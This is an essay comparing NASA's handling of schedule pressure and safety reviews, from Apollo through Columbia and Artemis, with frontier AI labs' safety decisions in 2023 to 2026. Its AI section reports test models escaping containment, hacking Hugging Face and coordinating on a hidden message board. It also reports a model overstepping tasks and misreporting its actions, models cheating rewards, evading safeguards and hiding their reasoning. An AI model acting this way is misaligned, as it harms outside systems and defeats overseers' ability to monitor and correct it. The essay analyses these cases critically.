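The records from August suggest reasons other than the Soviet program. Low wrote down the arguments almost daily and never mentioned the Soviets. Slayton's account of his talk with Borman doesn't mention them either, as The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* points out. In April the CIA had estimated that a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon was possible in the second half of 1968 but more likely in 1969. The uncrewed Zond 5, the first Soviet spacecraft to loop around the Moon and return, flew in September,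 after Low made his proposal.

Low may have left the Soviet tests out of his notes because the notes were unclassified and the intelligence was secret, but he could have mentioned the newspaper coverage. The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* concludes that the schedule drove the decision, and the late lunar module is enough to explain why Low made his proposal when he did. But NASA's *Considered Changes to Apollo 8* lists the intelligence reports among his worries.

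Pressure from the space race is more likely to have mattered in the autumn, when NASA had to give final approval. Zond 5 had impressed Webb, according to Time's *Evaluating Zond*, and another Soviet craft was about to make the same trip. Phillips listed "a significant new international achievement" among the benefits of success.

### Webb's condition

Webb and Mueller were at a United Nations conference in Vienna when the group met in Washington. Mueller was reluctant at first because he did not want NASA to announce a plan that it might have to abandon if Apollo 7 went badly. He agreed the next day, on the understanding that NASA would say nothing definite until Apollo 7 had flown. Webb was shocked and inclined to refuse. Paine and Phillips sent Webb a seven-page cable, and on August 16 he agreed that they could prepare for the lunar flight but could speak publicly only of a flight in Earth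 orbit.

The next day, Phillips, Low and the others worked out how to handle this. They would plan everything for a flight to the Moon, because that plan had to allow for staying in Earth orbit anyway, in case the third stage failed to restart. NASA announced on August 19 that the lunar module was off the flight and that the agency would decide the mission's content after Apollo 7. The announcement was accurate, but it left out the lunar flight they were preparing.

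The secrecy briefly weakened the change control that NASA had tightened after the fire. Early in August Phillips had begun reviewing late changes every week, because there were so many in Florida that they threatened the schedule. On August 16 Low approved several changes to the Apollo 8 spacecraft without telling the people involved why. He noted that his board had firmly rejected many of them shortly before. The changes may all have been sound, but engineers who didn't know where the spacecraft was going couldn't judge whether they suited the mission.

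Apollo 7 flew from October 11 to 22 with three astronauts aboard. The spacecraft did better than Low had expected, and its main engine fired eight times without a failure, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. The flight met Webb's condition, although by then Webb had retired and Paine was running the agency.

The condition gave NASA a real chance to stop, but it also made stopping harder, because by November the crew had trained for the Moon for almost three months and the rocket was on the pad. Gerald Smiley of General Electric told the final review that anything less than lunar orbit would set the program back.

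### The people who objected

On November 4 Mueller wrote to Gilruth that he was worried because he had seen "no real criticism" of the flight. He warned that if it failed, people would say anyone should have known better than to try it so soon. He asked for Gilruth's thoughts before a meeting with the contractors' executives on November 10.

Most of the executives voted yes, including Hilliard Paige, who had warned NASA about fire in 1966. Walter Burke of McDonnell Douglas, which built the third stage, preferred a flight that looped around the Moon without going into orbit. On that path the Moon's gravity bends the spacecraft back toward Earth, so the crew does not need a large engine firing to get home. In an oral history published by NASA, Faget recalled that his early plans for lunar flight had started with a similar loop, partly because it was fairly safe. Kraft had insisted on orbit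 from the beginning because a loop would teach NASA much less about navigating near the Moon.

Pratt & Whitney, which made the fuel cells that supplied electricity, had a narrower objection. One of the cells' temperatures had been abnormal on Apollo 7, and the company wanted to replace some pump motors. Low refused, arguing that the new parts would add only a little margin and that the worst case would not endanger the crew. The launch center could not promise to open systems it had already tested without damaging them. The company's program manager still disagreed, and Low reported the dispute to the executives in detail.

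Two other objections concerned the purpose of the flight. Gordon MacDonald, a member of Mueller's outside science and technology committee, thought that the risks far outweighed the benefits. Bellcomm, headquarters' engineering adviser, argued that lunar orbit was much more dangerous than Earth orbit, and that NASA should go there only if doing so reduced the total number of flights before a landing.

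Paine wanted the risk expressed in numbers. Mueller told him on November 11 that his staff had tried to calculate it and that the result was less positive than he had hoped. Mueller concluded that, in general, fewer flights meant less total risk. Gilruth replied that this was like saying "the faster you drive your car, the safer you are" because you spend less time on the road.

Both men had a point, and which of them was right depends on the risks involved. Suppose a practice flight has a chance q of killing its crew, and the landing has a chance r of doing so without practice and a smaller chance s with it. The practice flight lowers the total risk only if it removes more danger than it adds, which means (1 − q)(1 − s) must be greater than 1 − r. With invented figures of 3 percent for q, 10 percent for r and 5 percent for s, the total risk falls from 10 percent to about 8 percent. If practice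 only cuts the landing risk to 8 percent, the total rises to nearly 11 percent. Nobody at the meeting could supply the three numbers, so the managers relied on judgment. They recommended a sequence without the E mission. NASA dropped that mission after Apollo 8 succeeded, so the program eventually met Bellcomm's condition.

### One engine

Most of the added danger of lunar orbit came from relying on a single engine. The service module's main engine had to fire to slow the spacecraft into orbit and again to bring the crew home. If it failed the second time, the crew would be stranded in lunar orbit. On a later mission, the lunar module's descent engine could serve as a backup, but Apollo 8 carried only a lunar module test article with no working engine.

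In *Apollo 8 Mission Selection*, a memorandum asking for approval, Phillips (1968) listed this among the arguments against the flight and explained why he accepted it. Every system that kept the crew alive had a backup except two parts of this engine, the injector and the thrust chamber, and both were simple and strongly built. Flying without a heavy lunar module also left more propellant in reserve. The spacecraft would use about 29,000 of its 40,000 pounds, leaving more than a quarter.

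Paine had asked about the engine in October. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, Mueller reported that it had failed to fire four times in 3,200 attempts across all its versions, and that the current version had never failed. This was far better statistical evidence than NASA had for the Saturn V, which had flown twice and had serious faults the second time. But nearly all of the firings were on the ground, and NASA had just learned from the igniter lines that a ground test could mislead.

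The flight plan also let NASA put off the most dangerous step. If something went wrong in Earth orbit, the crew could stay there. If something went wrong on the way to the Moon, they could turn back early or loop around it without entering orbit. They would have to rely on the engine to get home only after entering lunar orbit, and by then controllers would have monitored the spacecraft for three days.

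Phillips sent his recommendation on November 11. Paine heard from the program managers, the center directors and his own staff, telephoned Borman, and approved the flight the same day. NASA announced it on November 12. In his written approval, Paine ordered everyone in the program to report any new problem that might increase the risk. He also listed the people who had advised him, including NASA's safety director and Thompson, who had led the fire investigation. The list did not include the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created 15 months earlier.

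The Space Review's *Spooky Apollo* recounts that Newsweek prepared two covers for the end of Apollo 8's flight, "Apollo Triumph" and "Apollo Tragedy". The spacecraft left on December 21, orbited the Moon and landed safely on December 27.

### What NASA gave up

The schedule sometimes favored a safer mission. In October 1968 Phillips proposed that on the first landing only one astronaut should go outside the lunar module, for about two hours, and that the main package of scientific instruments should wait for a later flight. Training to set up the instruments would have taken 180 hours, which the crew could spend practicing the landing instead. The simpler mission was safer and easier to prepare, but it would do less science. Some scientists objected, and NASA later revised the plan so that both astronauts went outside.

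| Decision | What the schedule favored | What the evidence showed | Who decided | What NASA conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the second uncrewed lunar module flight, March 1968 | One flight fewer | Apollo 5 had mostly worked; the engine cutoff came from computer settings | NASA's managers | The next lunar module would carry a crew |
| Put a crew on the third Saturn V, April 1968 | No third uncrewed test | Three kinds of failure on Apollo 6, with repairs still unproven | Webb, on Phillips's advice | The flight would be uncrewed if the repairs failed |
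| Prepare Apollo 8 for the Moon, August 1968 | Using a rocket and command module that were ready | Lunar module not ready before March; no crew had yet flown the new command module | Webb, after Mueller agreed | No commitment until Apollo 7 had flown |
| Send Apollo 8 into lunar orbit, November 1968 | Early practice for the landing | Apollo 7 a success; no spare for the main engine | Paine | Three chances to turn to an easier flight |
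| Limit the first moonwalk, proposed October 1968 | Less training | No experience of working on the Moon | Phillips proposed; NASA later revised | Some of the science |

NASA kept a fallback in all of its riskier decisions except the cancellation of the lunar module test, so it did not simply redefine what was safe to meet the deadline. But the people making these decisions were also responsible for landing on the Moon by 1970. The strongest objections to Apollo 8 came from people without that responsibility, and they could not stop the flight.

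### How much time was left

When Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, NASA had 164 days left of the 3,142 between Kennedy's speech to Congress and the end of 1969, or about 5 percent.

At Low's pace of one launch every ten weeks, NASA could have tried again in September and November if Apollo 11 had failed to land but its crew had been unharmed. His schedule had the ninth Saturn V launching on February 5, 1970. Mueller's plan of November 1967 had reserved the first landing attempt for that rocket or a later one, but NASA landed with the sixth. If it had flown every step of the 1967 plan at the 1968 pace, it would have missed the deadline by five weeks. NASA therefore had to cut the test program to meet the date, even if no single cut was necessary.

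### Management and luck

Good management explains a lot of this. NASA found the worst faults in the Saturn V before anyone rode on it. Its engineers had plausible explanations for the engine failure, but they broke eight fuel lines in tests to be sure. Webb refused to commit to a Moon flight on enthusiasm alone. When the lunar module ran late, Low saw reason to rearrange the flights instead of rushing the module, which could have led to another disaster like spacecraft 012.

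But 164 days was much less than the 17 or 18 months of delay the fire had caused. Another accident on that scale between Apollo 7 and Apollo 11 would have ended the chance of landing on time, so five crewed flights in a row had to go well. If each had a 90 percent chance of avoiding a long delay, a respectable rate for machines this new, the chance that all five would avoid one was only 59 percent. By the formula that applies to two clean flights, five flights without a loss can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45 percent.

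The clearest sign that Apollo 8 had been lucky came in April 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon. The crew moved into the lunar module, lived on its oxygen and used its engine to get home. Low and Phillips had told the executives in November 1968 that Apollo 8 could not return safely without a working main engine and at least 60 hours of oxygen. Apollo 8 had no lunar module, so a similar explosion would almost certainly have killed its crew.

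## What happened to NASA's reviews after the landings, 1970 to 2003

The oxygen tank that exploded on Apollo 13 had passed every review NASA required. A heater inside the tank maintained its pressure, but the two thermostatic switches meant to turn the heater off at about 27°C had been unsuitable for five years.

### A switch nobody changed

In 1962 North American specified that the heater in Apollo's oxygen tank would run on 28 volts, the voltage of the spacecraft's own supply. Beech Aircraft, which made the tank, used switches rated for 30 volts. In 1965 North American raised the specification to 65 volts for pressurizing the tank, because the launch center used that voltage to do it faster. Beech never asked its supplier for switches with a higher rating. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board, neither North American nor NASA's Houston center checked the switches against the new voltage.

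Configuration management was meant to catch this kind of mistake. The Apollo 13 Review Board noted that controls in the early 1960s were looser than later ones, but NASA then had five years of stricter reviews in which to find the mistake. Its tests could not find it because nobody ever made the switches open with the current on. In normal use, the tanks stayed full enough to keep the switches cool and closed. The board also pointed out that nearly identical tanks had worked on every crewed flight from Apollo 7 to Apollo 12.

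Before the Apollo 13 flight, workers at North American's plant jolted one of the spacecraft's oxygen tanks when they tried to lift its shelf with one bolt still in place. The jolt probably displaced a loose filling tube. In March 1970, after a countdown rehearsal, technicians in Florida could not empty the tank in the normal way, so they ran its heater for about eight hours to drive the oxygen out. When the heater's safety switches began to open, the current arced and welded them shut. Parts of the heater probably reached 540°C and ruined the insulation on nearby wires. Nobody checked a meter on the control panel that would have revealed the fault. Nearly 56 hours into the flight, the damaged wires short-circuited and started a fire in the tank.

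The technicians had put their improvised procedure through change control and telephoned the right organizations. But project officials weren't told about the jolt to the tank, nobody knew about the problem with the switches, and the test document allowed 65 to 85 volts with no time limit. The board concluded that NASA would have replaced the tank if it had known that the heater had damaged it.

Engineers had also examined the high-pressure oxygen system after the Apollo 1 fire but missed the danger in the tank, which contained Teflon-covered wiring and two electric motors surrounded by oxygen. Change control could not protect the crew from effects that nobody thought to look for.

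### The seal that kept eroding

NASA carried its readiness reviews and change boards over to the reusable space shuttle, which first flew in 1981. In 1982 President Reagan set the goal of making access to space routine, and by 1985 NASA was flying nine missions in 12 months.

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. On a number of flights, hot gas eroded the rings or blew past them. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger for the President, concluded that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, tested the joint well enough to find out why, and that both came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts these findings.

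Challenger was due to launch on January 28, 1986, after a freezing night. The coldest earlier launch, at well above freezing, had produced one of the worst leaks. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in a teleconference the evening before. Scientific American's *With a Planned Moon Launch, NASA Must Put Safety First* names Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald among those who warned NASA. Managers at the Marshall center challenged the evidence, which was thin, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. Its managers then overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

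Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The commission found that NASA had made the contractor prove that launching was unsafe, when the contractor should have had to prove that it was safe. It also found that the objections never reached the people who made the final decision, who would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts.

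The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25 flights was 22 percent by the engineers' estimate and 0.025 percent by the managers'. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, which is far from proof of the engineers' figure but makes the managers' figure very hard to believe.

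Later evidence supports the engineers' view. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated the shuttle's reliability at 97 to 99 percent. By February 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, a success rate of just over 98 percent.

### Drift or surrender?

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found plenty of schedule pressure at NASA. The rising flight rate had compressed crew training, used up spare parts and kept people busy with near-term problems. These findings fit the obvious explanation for the accident, that managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead because they were behind schedule.

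The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that managers had followed NASA's rules. Each time a booster came back with eroded rings, engineers and managers analyzed the damage, decided there was still enough margin, and flew again. Each decision was a small step from the last, and they took each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster.

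The teleconference is the main difficulty for Vaughan's account, because Thiokol's engineers clearly did not think the risk was normal that night. But the company had cleared earlier flights after finding eroded rings, and this time it objected to the cold. The managers' 1-in-100,000 estimate also fits her account better, since people who believe that figure aren't knowingly gambling. Managers had good reason to give outsiders a low number, though, which weakens this evidence.

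Feynman's explanation combines the two. He wrote that engineering often cannot keep up with a fixed launch schedule, so people subtly alter the safety criteria, with arguments that seem logical, to certify flights in time. In his view this left the shuttle with "a chance of failure of the order of a percent". If he was right, schedule pressure made the shuttle less safe through years of small decisions, and replacing the managers who approved the last one would not have fixed much.

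### A date on a screen saver

In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and late, and NASA had to persuade the White House and Congress that it could keep a schedule. It chose February 19, 2004, as the launch date for a section called Node 2, which would complete the American core of the station. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the second shuttle accident, the date was realistic when NASA approved it.

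By the summer of 2002, repairs and other delays had used up most of the spare time in the schedule, and NASA still had to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Managers briefed NASA's Administrator every month on the shuttle and station programs, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the days of margin left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

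The shuttle's external fuel tank was not supposed to shed debris, but its foam insulation came off and hit the shuttle throughout the program. Reviewers gradually came to treat this as a maintenance problem rather than a safety problem. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from a ramp near the front of the tank hit a booster. For the first time, NASA did not classify a known loss of foam from that ramp as an in-flight anomaly, which it would have had to resolve formally. It assigned an investigation instead, due after the next launch.

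At the readiness review for that launch, the tank's managers argued that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. Only three of those flights were known to have lost foam from the ramp, so the record gave little evidence of what such a loss could do. By the formula used for the Saturn V, three harmless losses cannot rule out a 63 percent chance that the next one will be fatal. NASA's headquarters safety office put the probability that the ramp would shed no foam at 99 percent. The board later found that the ramp had shed foam on about one flight in ten.

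Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, and 82 seconds later foam from the ramp struck its left wing. In 1988, after a similar strike, Mission Control had asked a crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia did not carry the arm, and managers declined to ask for images of the shuttle in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, mostly wanted to know what the strike would mean for the next flight. She looked up the argument the tank's managers had made in October and wrote to a colleague, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She had attended the October review and had not questioned the argument. On February 1 Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its seven astronauts.

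Senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure to meet the date. The workforce disagreed, and one employee said of the pressure that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does". The board sided with the workforce, but cautiously, concluding that the date may well have subtly influenced how managers handled the foam. Columbia was not going to the station on this flight, but NASA planned to refit it for station flights as soon as it returned.

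Both sides of the Challenger dispute can find support in the Columbia accident. NASA had grown more accepting of foam loss over two decades, starting long before anyone set a date for Node 2, as Vaughan's account would predict. But managers downgraded the problem in the same months that their schedule was running out of margin. The clearest sign of schedule pressure is that by December 2002 they expected Node 2 to be one or two months late but kept the target date.

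### What stayed on paper

On paper, the shuttle program kept much of the Apollo system, including a change board, formal readiness reviews and a certificate that managers signed before each flight, but the staff and funding for them had changed.

| | Apollo | Shuttle before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's annual budget, in 2002 dollars | $24.7 billion (1965) | $14.9 billion (2002) |
| Workforce | Grew to about 400,000 | Fell from 30,091 to 17,462 in nine years |
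| What could give way | Cost | Safety margin |
| Evidence for flying with a known fault | Eight fuel lines broken in tests, then a redesign | Past flights that had survived the fault |

The third row follows from Phillips's rule about cost, schedule and reliability. Apollo's managers could spend more to meet their deadline, but the shuttle's managers had a fixed date and a budget that lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. Of the three, only reliability could decline without anyone noticing immediately.

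The cuts included people who checked the work. The number of NASA employees on the shuttle fell from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,718 in 2002, and the number at headquarters fell from 120 to 12. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, who had backed the Apollo 8 flight, called the shuttle mature and reliable and advised NASA to cut its safety and quality staff, saying this would not reduce safety. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the outside body that Congress had created after the Apollo 1 fire, replied that the idea "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA went ahead and in 1996 gave a single contractor, United Space Alliance, much of the inspection work that its own employees had done.

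The burden of proof is harder to compare between the two periods. After Apollo 6, NASA wanted test evidence that the Saturn V's repairs worked before a crew flew on it. But in the dispute over Apollo 8's pump motors, Low left it to Pratt & Whitney to show why the old motors were dangerous, much as Marshall later did with Thiokol. Apollo's managers were more demanding about faults they had seen in flight, and they had the money to test them.

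NASA had also missed two chances to give its safety staff real authority. The safety offices it set up after the Apollo 1 fire had no clear power to stop a flight. The Rogers Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and each center's safety staff kept reporting to the center's director.

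Hal Gehman, who chaired the Columbia board, blamed "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board wanted an independent engineering authority to be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on any exceptions to them, so that a program manager short of time could no longer grant an exception alone. This was one of 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the shuttle flew again. The board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

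### Schedule pressure on the return to the Moon

NASA now plans to land astronauts on the Moon again in 2028 under its Artemis program. Its Administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants the landing to happen before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands a crew. Like Apollo, the program faces both a political deadline and pressure to beat a rival.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has more freedom than it had in 1967 and reports to Congress as well as to the Administrator. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) identified risks in the Artemis plans, and the next report, published in February 2026, was blunter. The panel judged the planned Artemis III landing to be high risk because of its "stacking of firsts", which included the first refueling in space, the first use of new spacesuits and the first landing near the lunar South Pole. It wanted assurance that schedule pressure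 would not override sensible testing, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* (2026). It also set out principles for NASA's technical authority, and Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists independence from cost and schedule pressure first.

Within days of the panel's report, NASA changed Artemis III to a test in Earth orbit, where a crew will practice docking with the new landers. The panel had asked for this kind of change, but Isaacman said when the report came out that NASA was already making changes, so the panel may only have strengthened a decision he had nearly made. The new plan resembles Apollo's step-by-step series of missions.

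The pressure then moved to Artemis IV, which became the first landing. In June 2026, after a New Glenn rocket exploded, Isaacman looked for another rocket to launch the first of Blue Origin's landers so that NASA could keep the Artemis dates (Spaceflight Now, *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers*, 2026). In October the panel announced that it would formally recommend re-examining Artemis IV. Its reasons were that SpaceX's lander must refuel in orbit, which nobody has demonstrated with its very cold propellants, and that the panel had heard this would take 22 launches (Smith, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, 2026). SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the number at six to eight.

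NASA requires only one landing without a crew, followed by an engine restart. It does not require the lander to take off and return to lunar orbit before astronauts depend on it to do so. Apollo flew its lunar module once without a crew and twice with one before trying to land.

The day after the panel's meeting, NASA said Artemis III was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA also said that its changes had improved the chances of a 2028 landing, and that it would choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers only when testing showed which was better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

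## Release dates and safety tests at AI labs, 2023 to 2026

NASA publishes its flight plans and target dates, so its safety panel can dispute them in public. Frontier AI labs disclose much less. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but most people first heard of that date on September 28, when the company abandoned it. Outsiders learn about the labs' schedules and safety tests mainly from company posts, interviews with executives, and anonymous employees who talk to reporters.

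The record of labs stopping work is also recent. OpenAI halted some of its training in August 2026, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

### Who decides, on paper

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If a model reaches the level of dangerous ability that OpenAI calls High, the company may not release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

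Much like the materials board in Houston that questioned the cable in spacecraft 101, the advisory group can make recommendations, but the people who want the product finished make the decision.

OpenAI's board has more power than that in principle. In November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday and rehired him within the week (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). The dispute was about who should run the company, and no release depended on it. But any director who later considered overruling Altman on a release would have remembered that week.

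In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

That July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." This is good evidence of pressure to race, because the signatories were describing their own employers. The claim also helps those employers, since a company is harder to blame for going fast if the public believes it can't slow down alone.

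### The summer of 2026

According to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted access to OpenAI's. This was the only recorded stop that year imposed by anyone outside the labs, and it came after the models had gone on sale.

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a controlled environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also hacked four other services, which the company had not named by mid-August. OpenAI staff told a security conference that the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely was a basic precaution.

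The break-in happened during internal testing, so the damage did not depend on any of these models being released. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly large training runs and its own staff's use of frontier models. It acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. NASA had made a similar mistake before the Apollo 1 fire, when it left the test that killed the crew off its list of hazardous tests. It is unclear whether the runs that attacked Hugging Face fell outside OpenAI's monitoring, because the company had still not published a full technical account when it announced its new safeguards on August 18.

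On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this only the night before, after several days of tests and advice from experts. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the model. It acted without waiting for proof of the danger, whereas the Rogers Commission had criticized NASA for requiring such proof before the Challenger launch.

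OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued.

OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the runs it monitors, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, a small sum for a company of this size. The delays probably cost more, but OpenAI didn't say how much.

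The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," but its own post makes that hard to accept fully. The post lists the incident first of the two developments behind the changes and describes stopping some work immediately after it. It seems that the hack started the work on safeguards and the results on Astra made it urgent.

One of the changes gave OpenAI employees below the top of the company some power to pause training and test runs. The company's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, the company expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is stronger than any NASA gave its safety offices in 1967, because nobody has to show that the danger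 is real before stopping. It does not let these teams block a release.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it to the public as GPT-6 Astra within the next ten days, no more than five weeks after the first warning.

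Five weeks may have been enough, since OpenAI had strengthened its test environments, expanded its monitoring and added safeguards against misuse, and software changes take less time than rebuilding a rocket stage. But the company itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the schedule slipped, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing that month. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

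In September, OpenAI and Anthropic moved closer together on slowing AI development. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival labs, at a staff meeting. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The shortage gave OpenAI reasons besides safety to welcome a slower race, so Altman's openness to a pause is weaker evidence of caution than it would otherwise be. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him.

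### The release that OpenAI dropped

GPT-6.1 Astra was to be the next test of that agreement. OpenAI had designed it to handle complex tasks with less human supervision than GPT-6 Astra needed, and could have announced it at its developer conference on September 29. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed this within hours.

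Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorized and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes reports that the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking and used outside tools in unsafe ways. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

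These are serious faults in a model meant to work alone. A user who can't watch every step has to rely on the model's report of what it did, so a model that oversteps and then misreports what it did is much harder to correct than one that only oversteps.

Press accounts, however, do not identify the two evaluations or give failure rates. The public evidence therefore does not show whether GPT-6.1 Astra did slightly or far worse than GPT-6 Astra, or how well GPT-6 Astra did. How well GPT-6 Astra did matters because that model was already on sale.

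Comparing a new model with the last one is a sensible way to check that safety hasn't got worse, but it doesn't limit how unsafe either model may be. In a hypothetical example, a model that exceeds its authority on one task in 1,000 and is given 10 unsupervised tasks a day will overstep about once every 100 days. If its successor fails at the same rate but is good enough that the user gives it 100 tasks a day, it will overstep about once every 10 days. It would still pass a test that only compared the two models' failure rates per task. NASA's reviewers did something similar with the space shuttle when they treated the damage on earlier flights as the standard for the next one.

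OpenAI did better than that here, because it stopped a model that had regressed. The company lost an announcement at its own conference and a planned October product, but it still had GPT-6 Astra, which was a few weeks old. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that it had also released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before. A lab with nothing else to sell and a rival about to launch would have found the same decision much harder.

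Jain also said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe whether it used them internally or shipped them to customers. The company had announced the week before that it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools. On the day it dropped the release, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that a lab should have to write down its safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. At that point the proposal was a set of early, nonbinding guidelines.

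### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. They also said that these models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and that internal tests had shown them to be difficult or perhaps impossible to contain.

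Her sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but researchers said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version. If so, passing a safety test becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve, even when the lab allows plenty of time for testing.

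Some sources thought the problem could be solved, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the idea of internal use by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility started in training and covered its own use of a model. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work.

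Neither reply denied that the employees were worried. But Mills's sources were anonymous, some worked outside the companies, and the word "many" is imprecise. Two dozen people can't be assumed to represent thousands, and those with the strongest fears are the most likely to contact a reporter. The account is credible mainly because it fits what the companies had already admitted. OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into other companies' systems, and its safety chief had described a model that misreported its actions.

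Anthropic was right that internal deployment isn't safe in itself, and the Hugging Face hack is the best evidence of this. The employees' fears are therefore about more than release dates. A lab that responds to a failed safety test by restricting the model to its own researchers has complied with the release requirement, but the danger may remain. The lab can also use the model to build the next one faster.

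### Anthropic waits six weeks

Six days after Mills's article, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had already postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time." It wanted at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

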